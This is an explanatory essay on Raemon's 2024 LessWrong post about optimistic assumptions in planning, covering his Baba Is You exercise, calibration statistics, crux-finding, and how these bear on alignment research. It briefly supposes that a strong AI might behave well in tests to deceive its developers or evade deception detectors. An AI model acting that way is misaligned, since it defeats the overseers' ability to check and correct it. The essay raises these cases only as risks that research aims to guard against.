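# Raemon on optimistic assumptions and long-term planning in AI alignment work

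## Yudkowsky's complaint and Raemon's planning exercise, 2022 to early 2024

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems, including ones far more capable than their builders, pursue the aims people intend. Much of their work concerns systems that do not exist yet, so they have to plan on assumptions that nobody can check yet. In July 2024 Raemon, who moderates the discussion forum LessWrong and is on the team that runs it, published *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* there. "Cope" is internet slang for a comforting belief held to avoid facing a bad situation. Raemon had watched alignment researchers plan their way through a puzzle game and assign about 70% probability to guesses they had just called doubtful. He saw this as a small-scale example of something Eliezer Yudkowsky often complains about in the field.

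Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment. In a long list of arguments from 2022, he holds that the decisive part of alignment is a one-shot problem, which people must solve on the first attempt, with no trial runs. Researchers can learn much from weak systems whose failures do little harm, but some problems may appear only in strong systems. For example, a strong system might behave well in tests to deceive its developers. If a strong enough system fails, nobody is left to correct the mistake. He adds that people would probably find the answer if they had unlimited retries. Other researchers dispute how much of alignment is a one-shot problem, and how far experiments on present systems can replace the missing trial runs.

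### Acting on an assumption and believing it

The complaint appears in a LessWrong post of April 1, 2022, in which Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Some readers took the post for an April Fool's joke, but a colleague at MIRI explained, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that only the title and the last answer were jokes. Yudkowsky assumes that humanity will very probably fail at alignment, and suggests that people judge their work by how much it adds to the log odds of survival, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of survival. On this scale, doubling a tiny chance of survival adds about one bit, whether the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 1% to 2%.

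Further down, an imagined questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and asks whether to act as if it will work, since everyone dies anyway if it doesn't. The argument has some force. If all the worlds in which the scheme fails are equally lost, whatever anyone does in them, a planner gives up nothing by preparing only for the world in which it succeeds.

Yudkowsky answers no, for several reasons. He expects that if things go well, it will be because some part of the gloomy picture turns out wrong in a way nobody specified, and because people who kept an accurate view of their situation were ready to use the opening. Any particular hoped-for surprise is much less likely to happen than some surprise of any kind. He also thinks desperate schemes tend to do harm, since they draw resources away from better efforts and their inventors dismiss objections by saying that all is lost otherwise.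 He would also discount any untested scheme heavily, giving perhaps 50% to one that looks certain to work and 0% to one that looks 40% likely. He gives no data for these figures, and they are best read as rhetoric.

His most useful point is that people rarely stop at one such assumption and don't keep count. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they assume that away too. Suppose a plan needs three assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. The chance is higher if the assumptions tend to be true together, but it can't exceed 20%.

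The loss matters most when someone has to choose between plans. Suppose the plan just described would succeed 90% of the time if its three assumptions held. Its real chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8%, or about 0.7%. A rival plan depends on one assumption that has a 5% chance of holding, and would then succeed half the time, which gives 2.5%. The rival is more than three times as likely to work, but the first plan looks better, 90% against 50%, to someone who takes each plan's assumptions for granted. So the argument that nothing is lost by assuming success holds only when no other plan has a chance worth comparing.

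In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Raemon's summary of the complaint describes two ways that people adopt an assumption they would normally think unlikely because their plan fails without it. Some say openly that they may as well assume it, since all is lost otherwise. Others find reasons to think that the assumption was never doubtful, which Raemon considers worse. People can act on an assumption openly without changing how likely they think it is. For example, a card player who can win only if one particular card comes up will play for that card while knowing that it probably won't. People who convince themselves that the assumption was never doubtful raise their estimate of its probability without new evidence, which Raemon calls slipping into a more convenient world.

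It is debatable whether the first move is safe if one stops there. Yudkowsky thinks it isn't, because someone who plans every day inside an assumed world has already begun to live in it. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, takes its title from card games, where an "out" is a card that would still win the game. It grants for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximize the log odds of survival, but objects that "dying with dignity" is a depressing frame that may make them worse at doing so. The two sides need not disagree about the odds, since a good card player also counts the outs. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer considers the case for forced optimism because there is nothing left to lose, and concludes that people could still lose the time they have left to enjoy and their commitment to truth.

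### Practice for problems with poor feedback

Yudkowsky's remedy is largely an attitude, whereas Raemon wanted something people could train. The obstacle was getting feedback, which requires a cycle of acting, seeing the result and correcting course. One commenter on Raemon's proposal compared these feedback loops by their speed, noise and the amount of information they return. An archer sees where the arrow lands within a second or two. A high-frequency trader gets results just as fast, but chance makes them hard to interpret. A forecaster may wait months for an answer that carries only a few bits of information. Someone whose alignment plan depends on how a future system behaves may not get an answer until it is too late to use it.

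In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), Raemon claims that hard things are hard because their feedback loops are bad, and that work on preventing existential catastrophe has some of the worst. Raemon proposes that people can still learn to think better about such problems if they get good at inventing feedback loops and then practise a great deal. The proposal has five parts: hard exercises with clear answers, reflection after each one, a search for exercises closer to one's real goals, the same kind of reflection at work, and some room for activities that seem to help even if one cannot say why.

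Raemon used puzzles because they have clear answers. The first were from *Thinking Physics*, a collection of physics problems that need little formal mathematics, and Raemon tried to reach 95% confidence in each answer before looking it up. This was the innermost of three feedback loops. Raemon used the second to check for improvement at the puzzles, and the outermost to check for improvement in the day job. Raemon chose these puzzles because they were at hand, and expected that better starting exercises existed. Earlier rationality programmes had begun with large, vague goals and tried to make them a little more concrete. Raemon began with concrete exercises, then found it more promising to work from both ends at once, so participants in test workshops also had to say how a puzzle connected with their own jobs. The introduction to the wider series, also called *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*,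 gives an example from the vaguer end, which is to predict how one's own plans will turn out and become calibrated on those predictions.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen. When a well-calibrated person gives predictions a 70% chance, about seven in ten come true. A single prediction can't show whether someone has this skill, so a learner needs to make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right, which puzzles can make possible.

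It was unclear whether any of this would carry over to alignment. Raemon's longer-term hope was to train research taste, a researcher's sense of which directions will prove fruitful, in fields new to the researcher. *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* sketches a test in which a large group would work through difficult problems from several unrelated domains, in random order, over a few months, recording predictions about whether each approach would work. If people who met a given problem late in the programme did better on it than people who met it early, and better than a control group, that would suggest a general skill. The plan was expensive and still a first draft. Raemon had done only a couple of weeks of beta-testing by then, and wrote that it was "too early to tell if it actually works".

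One commenter argued that the emphasis on feedback loops was harmful for alignment. Feedback loops suit engineering, where people know what they are aiming at, but in an early science much of the work is finding the right question. The commenter gave the example of Darwin, who set out on the *Beagle* believing that species were permanent. It is not obvious that practice on well-posed problems would have led him to doubt this. Raemon replied that the harm was already happening, because people were drifting towards machine-learning work with quick results and away from the harder problems. Better feedback loops for open-ended thinking might draw some of them back. The disagreement is about whether anyone can design such a loop without narrowing the question to fit it, and Raemon's next exercise was a small attempt to do so.

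### The Baba Is You exercise

Raemon published the procedure in early 2024 as *Exercise*. It takes two to three hours and uses Baba Is You, a 2019 puzzle game by the Finnish developer Arvi Teikari. The player moves a creature called Baba around a grid and can push blocks that carry words. A row of words such as WALL IS STOP makes a rule, which holds only while the row is intact.

In a small invented level, a wall runs from top to bottom, with Baba on the left and a flag on the right. A channel of water one square wide runs just behind the wall, and a rock lies on Baba's side. The rules are BABA IS YOU, FLAG IS WIN, WALL IS STOP, ROCK IS PUSH and WATER IS SINK. Pushing the word STOP out of its row breaks the wall rule and lets Baba walk through walls. The water remains, and a player who has never seen the word SINK has to guess what it does.

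Players of Baba Is You normally experiment as they go, but Raemon requires them to work out a complete solution before making any move. A commenter explained that the game suits this exercise because players can plan in detail and still be surprised. Sudoku gives the solver all the information at the start, while a game like twenty questions consists of uncovering it. Baba Is You is closer to Sudoku because the whole level is visible, but a new rule may still behave unexpectedly. Raemon built a special first level for newcomers and recommended two others to people who had played a little. It is harder to choose a level for experienced players, because they tend to have stopped at a puzzle that was too difficult for them.

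The player first looks at the level for a while and writes down every detail that seems relevant, as well as any thoughts that come up. For each unfamiliar element, the player makes some guesses about what it will do. The player then writes a plan as a series of steps, with one or two backups where a step could go more than one way. A player who gets stuck sets a timer for ten minutes and tries to list at least ten strategies for getting unstuck, which may include dumb ideas or having a snack.

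Next the player gives each step a probability and asks what else might happen there. If some other outcome now seems likelier than the planned one, the plan has to change. Last, the player writes down a probability for the plan as a whole. For the invented level, a plan and three sets of estimates might look like this:

| Step | All steps familiar | SINK unfamiliar | SINK estimate raised |
|---|---|---|---|
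| Push STOP out of its row | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Walk through the wall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Push the rock through the wall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Push the rock into the water, which clears a path | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Walk to the flag and win | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| **Whole plan, if the steps are independent** | **59%** | **26%** | **46%** |

Even the first column may surprise people, because a plan with five steps that each feel nearly safe fails two times in five. The other two columns differ only in one number, which rises from 40% to 70%. A player could justify that increase by, for instance, noticing that the rock might also stay in place as a stepping stone, giving that a 30% chance, and seeing that the same moves would work in either case. Writing 70% because the plan needs it isn't justified, since the player has learned nothing more about water.

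The player carries out the plan only after this preparation. If it fails, Raemon asks whether the surprise came at a step the player had marked as uncertain or somewhere else. The player then returns to planning, with another ten minutes on strategy. After three earnest attempts, the player may explore the level freely. A ten-minute debrief then covers which thoughts helped, how the player could have reached the key idea sooner, and whether the approach would work on other problems.

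A single session is a weak test of calibration. Someone who correctly gives each of three plans a 59% chance of success will still fail all three about 7% of the time. The step-by-step estimates add more data, but if a plan fails at step two, the later steps go untested. Raemon recommended repeating the exercise a couple of times, then making plans for real goals that feel hard or confusing. Planning for real goals had so far taken people days instead of hours.

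Raemon had tested the exercise on about six people, including Raemon, and called it "still experimental". One aim was to prepare newcomers to alignment for research directions that offer little feedback. Raemon wrote in *Exercise* that it was unknown whether skill at planning a puzzle would transfer to such work.

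## What happened in the puzzle sessions, and what they show

Some months before the post appeared, Raemon gave the exercise to three junior alignment researchers, one at a time. Two were new to Baba Is You and the third had played a little. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* reports that each reached a hard level, looked at it for a while and decided it was basically impossible unless some guess about the game was true. Often they added that they wouldn't normally have thought the guess likely. Each still put it at about 70%, carried out the plan and found that the guess was false. The same thing happened with a second doubtful guess and then a third. All nine predictions were wrong, and only one researcher adjusted his confidence, saying on his second or third try that he had been wrong last time and would say 60%.

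Raemon suggests that 70% was a comfortable number, low enough to excuse a failure and high enough to justify going ahead. That is a guess about motives, and the procedure itself may have raised the estimates. Under the instructions in *Exercise*, players carry out a plan if they are confident in it. A player who writes 20% has to keep planning, so someone who has run out of ideas has a reason to write a higher number. If Raemon gave these three researchers the same instruction, some of the 70% estimates may have reflected little more than a wish to try the plan.

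Raemon's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and got similar results. Raemon gives the example of a player who was 90% sure of a plan that then failed, but doesn't say how many people took part or how many attempts they made, so these sessions can't be added to the count.

Raemon later ran the exercise with a mix of younger and more experienced people in AI safety, several of whom leaned pessimistic, and thought they did better overall. One made a correct plan on the first try. Another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of the chance of success. A third, whom Raemon calls Bob, expected the task to be hard but doable, gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance of success, and failed all three. Bob had expected surprises, but not the ones that came. Bob left shaken, unsure whether to believe in long-term planning at all, and alarmed at how confidently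 other people talked about events several steps ahead.

A reader asked whether the players had played the tutorial levels normally before they started planning in advance. Raemon replied that the two newcomers among the junior researchers had planned the first couple of levels by the same method and solved them. Raemon had forgotten this when writing the post, agreed that it weakened the post's rhetorical force, and promised to correct the text. The early levels are much easier because they are mainly meant to teach the rules.

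Other people tried the exercise without Raemon and described their results under *Exercise*. Most of them did well. One player solved both of the levels that Raemon recommends for people with some experience, each with the first plan they carried out. This player had already rejected many plans, some because they depended on a rule working in an unlikely way. The player took a chance of about 10% as a reason to look for another plan, which is the reverse of what the junior researchers did. Another player aimed for about 90% confidence and spent 40 to 45 minutes planning each of two levels. The first idea would have failed both times, but the player kept looking and found a solution. On an easier level, the same player found five possible solutions and rated them between 65% and 90%, and all five worked. A third player got stuck on one level alone, then solved another with a partner. These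 players chose to take part and report their results, and all of them had played before, so they had fewer unfamiliar rules to guess at. Their results show that people can plan Baba Is You levels in advance, but not how well newcomers estimate their chances.

### How surprising the failures are

If a guess rated at 70% fails 30% of the time, the chance that nine independent guesses all fail is 0.3⁹, or about one in 50,000. Counting one of the nine at 60% raises it to about one in 38,000. On its face, this is overwhelming evidence that the junior researchers were overconfident.

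The nine guesses were not independent, though. Each researcher made three, and a single misunderstanding of a level could make all three wrong. In the extreme case, where a wrong first guess guarantees two more wrong ones, there are only three independent results, and the chance that all three are failures is 0.3³, or 2.7%. That is still evidence against the estimates, but much weaker evidence. The dependence also doesn't justify the later estimates, because a player whose mistakes come in runs should trust the next guess less after a failure.

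If all nine guesses count separately, any true success rate above about 28% would produce nine failures less than one time in twenty. If only the three people count, that threshold is about 63%. So the sessions give good reason to think that 70% was too high, but they don't show whether the right figure was nearer 5% or 50%.

The successes on easy levels do little to change this. If each newcomer had solved two of them and given every plan a 70% chance of working, four of 13 predictions would have been correct. A well-calibrated player would do that badly about 0.4% of the time, assuming the predictions were independent. The way the players reached their levels matters more. The newcomers moved up until a level gave them trouble, and the third researcher began near where he had stopped playing. People who keep getting harder puzzles will eventually fail, but they won't necessarily be confident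 when they do. These players could see that the level was hard, since they had just called it basically impossible.

Bob's record is much weaker evidence, since three independent attempts that each have a 50% chance will all fail 12.5% of the time. Bob may have been perfectly calibrated about the chance of success and still wrong about which step would fail. That mistake matters even if the odds were right, because people who can't tell which step is weak don't know where to put a backup.

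It is also unclear why the mixed group did better. Its members had more experience on average and some were more pessimistic, but they may also have had easier levels or better luck. Raemon describes only three members and doesn't give the group's size.

### What a guaranteed solution justifies

The main objection in the comments was that the researchers' reasoning makes much more sense in a puzzle than it would elsewhere. One commenter set out the reasoning as a syllogism: there is a solution; if X is false, there is no solution; therefore X is true. The argument is valid, and its first premise is safe to assume because the game's designer made the levels to be solved. The commenter thought the researchers went wrong on the second premise, because they had searched the possibilities much less thoroughly than they believed.

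How much a guaranteed solution should raise the probability of X depends on that search. Suppose a player who doesn't yet know whether a level can be solved gives X a 5% chance of being true and providing the solution. The player also gives some probability to routes nobody has thought of yet, and some to there being no solution. If these possibilities exclude one another, learning that a solution exists rules out the last one and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. The table shows the result for three players who differ only in how much probability they give to unseen routes.

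| | Brief search | Careful search | Nearly complete search |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is true and solves the level | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| An unseen route solves it | 45% | 10% | 2% |
| There is no solution | 50% | 85% | 93% |
| **X, after learning that a solution exists** | **10%** | **33%** | **71%** |

After a brief search, X rises only to 5/(5 + 45), or 10%. For X to reach 70%, the player must give all the unseen routes a combined probability of about 2%. A newcomer who has looked at a level for a while and doesn't know what some of the words do can't justify that estimate. If nothing guarantees that the level has a solution, X should stay at 5%, no matter how much the plan depends on it.

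The later attempts are harder to defend than the first. Once X has failed, the player knows that the level has a solution other than X, so the claim that nothing else could work was false. The junior researchers then made the same claim about another guess, with nearly the same confidence. Laplace's rule of succession shows roughly how confident they should have been. For someone who starts with no view about how often such claims hold, it gives the next claim a one in three chance of being true after one failure, and one in four after two. The drop to 60% was much too small.

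Another commenter agreed that a player who finds a level impossible has almost certainly misunderstood something, but thought 70% far too high for the first guess at what that is. When this commenter proves to their own satisfaction that a puzzle can't be solved, they try all sorts of unlikely things. They recall that fewer than 10% of these desperate searches turn up anything that works, and the similarity to the 10% in the table is a coincidence. On the final level of Baba Is You, they had a detailed plan with one impossible step in the middle, and spent hours on that step. They eventually solved the level with a radically different approach, from what the table counts as unseen routes, that avoided the obstacle entirely.

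Baba Is You may have unusually many such cases. The same commenter thought its solutions were much harder to intuit than those of most puzzle games, and Raemon later passed on the remark that many levels suggest a few solutions that don't work. The failure rate in the sessions therefore reflects both the players' judgement and the designer's skill at misleading people. Experienced players could allow for this by distrusting any solution that looks forced, but newcomers wouldn't know to do so.

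A commenter proposed a harder version of the test, in which some levels have no solution and the player may write either a plan or a proof that none exists. The commenter expected even fewer people to succeed. This version would remove the excuse for raising X, but proving that a level has no solution could be difficult. *Baba is You is Undecidable* (2022) shows that no general procedure can determine whether any given level is solvable if levels can be arbitrarily wide. The proof recreates within the game a word-matching problem already known to be undecidable. Particular small levels may still have proofs, but a level subtle enough to fool anyone might need one that is harder to find than most solutions. It would be easier to ask players for the probability that the level has a solution, the probability that their own guess is right, and the probability that the solution is something they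 haven't thought of. Players would then notice any inconsistency among the three numbers before making a move.

Even a well-designed test of this kind would show only that players are too confident, while Raemon claims that they become too confident because they need the assumption. Psychologists have studied that kind of effect directly, with mixed results. In *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, Krizan and Windschitl (2009) summarize their meta-analysis of 30 experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome they could not influence. When people had to predict whether a marked card would come up, they said yes more often if it would win them something than if it would lose them something. When they gave a probability for a chance event instead, the effect essentially vanished. Only seven experiments dealt with events that were not pure chance, such as competitions and stock prices.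 These all asked how likely the event was and found an effect overall, but its size varied a great deal. The puzzle guesses are closest to this last kind, so Raemon's explanation is possible but not the obvious one. Krizan and Windschitl also stress that overoptimism alone doesn't show wishful thinking, since poor information and ordinary errors of reasoning can produce it too. Newer experiments by Jan Engelmann, Joël van der Weele and colleagues, reported by Neuroscience News, gave clearer results by including unpleasant outcomes. People were worse at recognizing patterns that might bring them an electric shock or a loss of money. A direct test of Raemon's explanation would ask two groups how likely an unfamiliar word is to behave in a certain way, and give only one group a level that depends on it. The level would have to be one that might have no solution, because knowing it could be solved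 would give that group a legitimate reason to answer higher.

### Effort that feels like progress

While practising alone, Raemon noticed the related problem of spending a long time on whichever part of a puzzle seemed to be going well, then finding that the work had been wasted. The post gives three examples.

One is forward chaining, or planning from the available moves towards the goal. Baba Is You levels often contain objects that are easy to push and open up new moves, but not the moves needed to win. Raemon often found it faster to backchain, or plan from the goal back to the moves that would produce it. In the invented level with the wall and the water channel, a player who starts with what is within reach may push the rock into a corner, where Baba can't pull it out. A player who starts from the flag sees the water in front of it and asks what could clear a path through. The rock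 is the only loose object in the level, so this player knows to keep it safe before touching anything.

Backchaining has limits even in this game. A commenter who had reached the advanced levels explained that most puzzles have one missing step, which must connect a position the player can reach to one from which the player can win. Knowing both ends rules out most candidates. Many Baba Is You levels have two missing steps with an unknown position between them, so the player knows only one end of each and has a much larger search. Another player who tried the exercise often settled the start and end of a plan, then spent a lot of time on the middle. In those cases it was better to drop the plan because the two ends couldn't be joined.

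In Raemon's next example, a strategy game player improves steadily, gaining 10 units of production or damage, say, and then reaches a stage that requires 100. If one player adds 10 units at every stage, and another gains 10 in the first stage and doubles the total at each later one, both have 20 after two stages. After five stages they have 50 and 160, and only the second survives a stage that requires 100. Raemon argues that the habits that produce steady gains are different from those that would find a way to double, so the player should ask early whether a jump in difficulty is coming.

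One reader couldn't recall a game that had gone this way. The reader remembered collecting armour and then meeting enemies whose attacks ignored it, and added that in many games a first-time player lacks the information to prepare. Raemon named They Are Billions and Slay the Spire as games that fit the description, and acknowledged that fictional examples don't necessarily generalize. The armour case needs a different remedy, since a player who had doubled their armour at every stage would still have lost.

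The last example is Raemon's first problem from *Thinking Physics*. Raemon listed several approaches, tried each one, looked for missed considerations, and built models and estimates. It all felt productive, but the answer was wrong. A study partner who relied more on thought experiments got it right. One problem and two people are little evidence about which method is better. The example does show that careful work can feel productive and still lead to a wrong answer, but not how often this happens. To find that out, Raemon would have to record how productive the work felt on many problems and compare that with whether each answer was right or wrong.

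A commenter thought the praise of backchaining contradicted the story of the junior researchers. The researchers seemed to have reasoned backwards from the goal to whatever assumption would make it reachable, and this had gone badly. The commenter thought they would have done better to play around with the level, which is closer to forward chaining. The commenter added that if the rules allowed only one attempt, the most useful thing would be to get more attempts.

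Raemon replied that the post had not made clear what the players were doing. Most of them had simulated moves in their heads until they got stuck, and only then made the doubtful assumption. Raemon had started out the same way. Raemon also learned through practice to look at a level and think without touching anything. This stayed useful when experimenting was allowed, because it made pointless fiddling easier to notice.

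This answers part of the objection. If the players worked forwards until they were stuck, their failures don't count against starting at the goal and planning backwards. But the step that produced the assumption does look like backchaining, because the players were asking what would have to be true for the plan to reach the flag. That is a reasonable question, and a player can use the answer to decide what to examine next. The players' mistake was to treat the answer as evidence that the assumption was true.

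## From puzzles to alignment research: Raemon's advice and the objections of July 2024

In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Raemon names four ways in which a puzzle differs from a long research project. The designer made the puzzle solvable, but also made it counterintuitive. The player has a small, fixed world to think about, knows what the question is, and finds out at the end whether the answer was right. Raemon concludes that it isn't quite fair to blame a player for falling for a planted false lead, but that puzzles are mostly easier and clearer than real scientific problems.

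Feedback may be the most important of the four. Failures that came quickly barely lowered the junior researchers' confidence, and work on future AI systems may bring no correction for years. If researchers have the same habit at work, which the sessions can't show, it should therefore do more damage there. One commenter saw something similar in energy debates, claiming that almost everyone believes either that clean technology can soon support a modern standard of living or that global warming isn't a major problem, but not both. The two claims are logically unrelated, so the pattern would suggest that people choose whichever belief makes the future bearable. The commenter gave no data, though, and political loyalties could produce the same split.

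Raemon's own experience suggests that practice on one kind of question may not help much with another. He got good at Open Philanthropy's calibration game within a couple of hours, but the skill didn't carry over very well when he began recording predictions about things he cared about. Decades of informal everyday predictions hadn't made him calibrated either. He expects calibration to be harder for puzzle guesses than in the game, and harder still for research plans, partly because it takes work to turn a plan into something one could bet on, which he suspects most researchers never do.

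Raemon expected people who spend years in a field to develop decent research taste, through trial and error and from mentors. But he doubted that it transfers well to fields they haven't mastered, and cited the stereotype of the brilliant physicist who applies oversimplified models to other people's subjects. Some alignment researchers have run successful experiments on current systems. Others have produced ideas such as logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Raemon saw no direct evidence that either kind of success would matter for superintelligent systems that pursue their own goals. He wrote "I think we are guessing" about what counts as good taste in this area. That may be too strong, since results on current systems are some evidence about later systems that resemble them, though nobody knew how close the resemblance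 would be.

Raemon thinks this should scare people in three lines of work. Theorists who attack the hardest parts of alignment get weak feedback or none, so an error in their first assumption can go unnoticed for years. Researchers who experiment on current machine learning systems get plenty of feedback, but whether it applies to superintelligent systems is unclear. Much of their work also helps make AI more capable, which Raemon thinks brings danger closer. For example, a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. People in policy can see some of the levers of power, but not how these fit together or whether they affect long-term safety. An advocate can tell whether a law requiring safety tests has passed, but may not know whether the tests would catch a dangerous system.

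Raemon admitted that "be scared" isn't very useful advice and that he had no great prescription. He was trying to invent better feedback loops, but didn't yet have a result that let him say "okay this clearly helps". For recommendations, he described the researchers who made him feel more hopeful.

### Predictions that could change a plan

He had described one of these practices in detail eight days earlier, in *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions*. A crux is something that would change a person's decision if it turned out differently. Raemon recommends starting with the decision, even if the question is vague at first, and then looking for something to observe. People who try forecasting often start by predicting whatever is easy to observe. He uses "fluent" to mean quick enough to do in the middle of planning.

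The planner first states the goal and finds at least two plans that they really believe in. Someone with only one plan would make the same choice whether they expected it to go "pretty well" or superbly. The planner then looks for facts that would favour one plan over the other, reduces the uncertainty about them, and chooses. Reducing uncertainty can require an experiment, but Raemon finds that it often helps just to ask himself what he honestly expects to happen. He writes down the answer with a probability and checks it later, so that his intuitions can improve. He uses Fatebook, a website that emails people when it is time to check a prediction.

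Ten days before one of his workshops, Raemon and a colleague each wrote predictions about it. The colleague predicted whether participants would still be using the techniques months later, while Raemon predicted whether people would pay for the workshop and whether his boss would want him to continue. He expected a first attempt to have many problems and had planned no follow-up coaching, so low use of the techniques wouldn't have made him stop, but he might have stopped if nobody had been willing to pay. He therefore made price the main question on the feedback form and advertised for people interested in future workshops. He also included some classes he was unsure about, because the main aim was to learn what needed work. The colleague thought funding would be easy to find and worried more about whether the training had any effect.

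Both sets of predictions were reasonable, but they measure different things, since people may pay for a workshop that doesn't improve their planning. A prediction can be a crux for whether a project continues but reveal little about whether the project is any good, so a planner needs at least one prediction about the project's purpose.

When a decision has no obvious observable result, Raemon might predict that a year later he will think it was pretty clearly correct. The word "clearly" matters because "probably correct" leaves too much room for argument. He also approaches the same decision from several sides. Someone thinking of leaving a job could estimate the chance of clearly regretting it and the chance of clearly being glad, and may find that the two estimates are inconsistent. For everyday practice, a follow-up post, *finding cruxes help reality punch you in the face*, suggests spending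 a minute or two before an hour's work on whether it is the best use of the hour. A two-minute check makes up for the time it takes if it prevents one wasted hour in every 30.

Evidence for the technique is thin. Raemon warned that fewer than half of his promising-looking ideas had worked out. One reader made four forecasts about a project in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and realized that some hoped-for results were unlikely without deliberate effort. Another worried that a low forecast could fulfil itself by making people try less hard. About three months after publication, Raemon reported that the technique had proved useful in some important ways. Six months earlier he had given fairly low chances that he would still be using most of his new techniques, but he had just used nearly all of them within a week, so his forecasts seem to have been too pessimistic. This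 shows that he found the techniques worth using, but not that his plans got better.

### The advice applied to one plan

Suppose Ana, a researcher, wants to spend a year building a lie detector for AI, a program that reads a model's internal activity and alerts people when the model is deceiving someone. She can apply two of Raemon's recommendations in one table by listing everything that has to go right for the work to reduce the risk of catastrophe, along with what she would do if each assumption were false.

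| What has to go right | Chance, if the rows above hold | What Ana would do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The detector works on small models trained to lie | 80% | Stop early and publish the failure |
| It also catches lies that nobody trained into a model | 50% | Collect more natural examples |
| It still works on much stronger systems | 30% | Study why it breaks, or change projects |
| A developer of such systems uses it | 50% | Ask developers what they would use |
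| The developer acts on its alarms | 60% | Work on rules for responding to alarms |
| **Whole plan** | **3.6%** | |

Each figure is conditional on the earlier rows holding, so Ana can multiply them without assuming the steps are independent. If she raised the third row to 70% because her plan needed it, the total would rise to 8.4% without any new evidence. Raemon also wants researchers to grieve for assumptions that turn out to be illusions. The last column may make this easier, because Ana already has something else to do if she gives up an assumption.

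Even with a total of 3.6%, the plan could be well worth a year's work for the small chance of preventing a catastrophe. Raemon also doesn't think everyone has to tackle the hardest part of alignment in one go. The list leaves out other benefits, such as what other researchers might learn from a failed detector. A longer list also tends to produce a lower total, since people hesitate to write 99% even where they should. The figure is most useful for comparing plans that Ana has broken down in the same way.

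Her second plan is to help developers decide in advance how to respond to alarms from existing monitoring tools, and she gives it a 2% chance of mattering. She can now look for a crux, a prediction whose outcome would change which plan she pursues. Whether a conference will accept her paper is not a crux, because she would continue either way. A better test is to train the detector on a small model and try it on one ten times larger. She thinks it has a 90% chance of passing if it would work on much stronger systems, and a 40% chance if it wouldn't, because the larger model is still far weaker than the systems she cares about.

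Ana's chance of seeing a pass is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%. A pass would raise the third row's probability from 30% to 0.27/0.55, or 49%, and a failure would lower it to 0.03/0.45, or about 7%. If the test affects only that row, the whole plan's chance rises to 5.9% with a pass or falls to 0.8% with a failure. Her second plan's 2% is between those figures, so the result would change what she does. If the second plan had a 0.5% chance, the test might still be interesting, but it wouldn't be a crux.

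Raemon also has more hope for people who learn from mentors with different viewpoints and try to combine those viewpoints. Ana could ask a theorist who expects strong systems to evade detectors, and an engineer who knows what companies will use, to fill in the middle column before they see her numbers. The rows where they disagree most are good places to look for another test. She could also spend some weeks on a different kind of problem, such as detecting bank fraud, and record how often her favoured approaches succeed, to find out where her intuitions stop working. If she is well calibrated on language models but not on fraud, she should be wary of her confidence about systems unlike those she has studied.

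None of this makes the numbers in the table correct. Raemon expects some readers to find all his advice insufficient, and he is hopeful about those who respond by looking for new ways to improve their chances.

### The opposite conclusion

One commenter thought the anecdotes could just as easily support the opposite conclusion, because if they show that abstract reasoning about unfamiliar subjects is hard, people should distrust arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe as well as plans to prevent one. The commenter saw a kind of confirmation bias in Raemon drawing only the lesson about plans.

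Raemon agreed that he had some confirmation bias. At first he thought the sessions looked just like what Yudkowsky complained about. He realized only later that they should also make people pessimistic about theoretical plans that bypass current machine learning and try to get the hard problem right on the first try. He said he had worked this into the post. He wasn't convinced that leaving out arguments for doom was a further sign of bias, since the post was about making plans. He put his own probability of doom somewhere between 10% and 90%.

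Another commenter argued that the players had repeatedly made optimistic assumptions because those assumptions supported a plan, not just through bad reasoning. If so, people should demand much stronger evidence that a plan will work, which is a more specific lesson than being less certain about everything.

The sessions don't establish that cause, however, and the players also made a mistake that supports the objector's case. They took their failure to see another route as strong evidence that there wasn't one. Someone who considers alignment hopeless because every known approach fails may be making the same mistake, though this doesn't make any particular plan more likely to work. Other commenters noted that the difficulty of abstract reasoning also counts against arguments that AI will turn out well by default. The objector agreed that such arguments can point in many directions, depending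 on what people already believe, and said that this had been the point.

A further reply compared alignment with cryptography, where the standard advice is never to design one's own encryption system. Overconfident people have repeatedly done so, and others have found serious flaws in their systems. A new system can fail in many ways, and an attacker needs to find only one. If ten parts must all work and each has a 30% chance of failing, the whole system works with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. On this view, uncertainty about the parts of a plan lowers the chance that the whole plan works.

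The calculation assumes that the parts fail independently and that none can make up for another. The table shows how much these assumptions matter when each part has a 30% chance of failing. In the middle row, the designers have an even chance of understanding the problem. Each part fails 5% of the time if they do and 55% of the time if they don't.

| Chance that the whole system works | All ten parts must work | One working part is enough |
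|---|---|---|
| Parts fail independently | 2.8% | 99.999% |
| Failures depend on the designers' understanding | 30% | 99.9% |
| All parts fail together or not at all | 70% | 70% |

It is hard to justify assuming that the parts of an alignment plan fail independently, because one misunderstanding of how AI systems work could affect every part. In the first column, correlation between failures raises the chance of success about tenfold, since the failures cluster in the same bad cases. But this clustering also makes backups less valuable, as the second column shows. Real plans probably fall between the columns, so the 2.8% figure illustrates how small risks add up and is not an estimate for alignment.

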